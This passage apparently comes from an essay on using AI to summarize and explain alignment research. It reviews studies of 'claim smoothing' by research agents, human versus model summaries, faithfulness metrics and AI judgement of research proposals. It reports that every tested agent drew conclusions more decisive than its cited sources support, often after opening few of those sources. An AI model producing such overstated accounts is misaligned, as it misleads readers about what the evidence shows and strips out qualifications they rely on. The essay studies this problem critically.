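Reports that combine many sources are harder. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. They define *smoothing* as drawing a conclusion more decisive than the cited documents support. To measure it, they had a model extract each report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading.

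Every system smoothed claims. On one of the four sets of questions, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarizing science, but that advice may not apply to long reports. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially smoothed.

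Part of the cause is that the systems open few of the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of OpenAI's models, opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
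|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions work much better when the model can also see the qualifications. For example, one report covered how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. The original version advised against ever freezing old knowledge permanently, although its own sources included methods that do so successfully. When the model was given the documents and the instructions, its new report listed both approaches.

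AISafety.info's chatbot also builds its answers from retrieved text. It searches a collection of alignment writing for passages related to the question, passes them to a language model, and cites them in the answer. The citations let a reader check where a claim came from, which is an advantage over a chatbot that answers without retrieving sources. But an answer can cite a real source and still overstate its conclusion if the search didn't return the part of the document that qualifies it.

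Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, since that wording encourages the model to choose one and leave out whatever complicates the choice. "Was Yudkowsky or Christiano right about takeoff speed?" has the same form, so a reader who asks it may well be told who was right without learning the crux of the disagreement. Asking what evidence would change each man's mind seems safer, though the study did not test this.

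### The intuitive story and the new example

A faithful summary can still be a poor explanation. Khoja's contest entry worked because he made up an example with two floor-cleaning robots that isn't in Wentworth's post. Alexander's takeoff post worked largely because he moved each argument next to its answer.

Models seem less likely to reorganize a text in this way. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from very long documents to science news. People rearranged and compressed the source more than the models did. Raters who didn't know who wrote the summaries ranked the human one above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on information and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4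 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

So an AI summary can read more smoothly than a human one and tell the reader less. Human summaries were still more informative and faithful when Liu and colleagues tried more specific prompts. But those prompts also asked for summaries, so the comparison is better evidence of how well models summarize than of how well they can teach. A reader can ask a model for an analogy, and for another if the first doesn't help, which a blog post doesn't allow.

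Liu and colleagues also found a problem with many tests of faithfulness, which count anything that isn't in the source as an error. By that standard, human summaries of the science news, where writers explain terms and add background, scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered once the checkers accepted claims that were true according to outside sources. A source-only test would mark everything about Khoja's robots as a hallucination, so a model might do well on it by never attempting the hardest part of distillation.

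This may explain some of the best results for AI. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, AI summaries of cancer research were 88.9% faithful, compared with 61.6% for summaries that experts had written for the public. But the AI summaries covered only ten papers, the expert summaries came from a different collection, and the AI summaries that scored 88.9% were written for scientists. Explaining a trial to patients requires background that scientists don't need, and a strict checker could mark that background as unfaithful.

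The AI's own plain-language versions were more readable than the human ones, but their score of 42.3 on a standard formula based on word and sentence length is still roughly college level. The formula doesn't measure whether an explanation has a good central idea, and neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues tested what readers understood. A fair test for alignment would give some students Khoja's robot examples and others a model's best attempt at explaining the same post, then ask all of them to classify a new robot's goals.

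### Judging which ideas matter

A distiller also has to choose what to explain. The closest test of this choice in alignment is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures whether a model prefers the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the scores differed by at least two points.

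The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result was at the edge of that range, and Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models scored within it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

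The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53% before any discussion. Discussion and the confidence filter raised it to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, which makes the models' failure more surprising but also means experts disagree about much of the field. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

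Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If these are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, whereas a researcher may prefer the proposal that strays from the question but would teach people more. With only 18 pairs, the low score could also be chance. If the fault is real, better training could fix it.

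Models have also fallen short of researchers when proposing new work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on papers up to 2025, with the research people published in 2026. The models were better at finding the directions a community would work on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursued. In blind review, experts rated proposals with no human counterpart lowest, which suggests that these were not generally opportunities people had missed.

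Neither test measures which *existing* idea most needs a better explanation. That depends partly on whether the idea is good, which TASTE comes close to measuring, and partly on how many people are trying and failing to understand it. A model could plausibly help identify where people are struggling by collecting the questions readers ask. Relying on a model to judge whether an idea is good is riskier, though people already do this to some extent. The newcomer who had Claude read close to 4,000 AI safety papers used it to sort them as well as summarize them.

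### Cheaper explanations, more papers

Explanations are getting easier to produce, but the amount there is to explain keeps growing. Liu and colleagues counted 278 papers about summarization in the main language-processing conferences and journals in 2025, about two and a half times the 110 published in 2020.

In Olah and Carter's formula, *a* + *bN*, help with writing lowers *a*, the cost of explaining one's own work. A good AI summary lowers *b*, the cost of understanding someone else's. More papers have the same effect on a reader as a larger *N*. In the earlier example of careful write-ups, each member of a group of 100 spent 40 + 2 × 100 = 240 hours. If AI halves the reading time but the number of papers doubles, the total is

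40 + 1 × 200 = 240 hours

and nobody has gained anything. If AI also cuts the writing from 40 hours to 10, the total falls only to 210, because in a large field nearly all the cost is in reading.

The saving on *b* also depends on how far readers can trust the summary. Suppose a summary takes half an hour to read, the original takes two hours, and one summary in four is seriously misleading. A reader who knows which summaries to distrust spends an average of one hour per paper. A reader who doesn't know has to check every summary against the original and spends two and a half hours per paper, longer than reading the original alone. Warnings like Alexander's admissions of confusion help readers decide what to check, and smoothing removes them.

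AI makes the most difference for work with few readers. The careful write-up in the example took 30 extra hours, and it needed ten readers to save that much time in total. If a model reduces the extra work to three hours, including the author's time to check the result, one reader is enough, and it becomes worthwhile to explain papers that no human distiller would have chosen. These explanations work best when the author publishes them. A commenter could correct Khoja's account of the robots where later readers would see it, but an error in a private chat usually reaches only the person who asked, who is least able to notice it.
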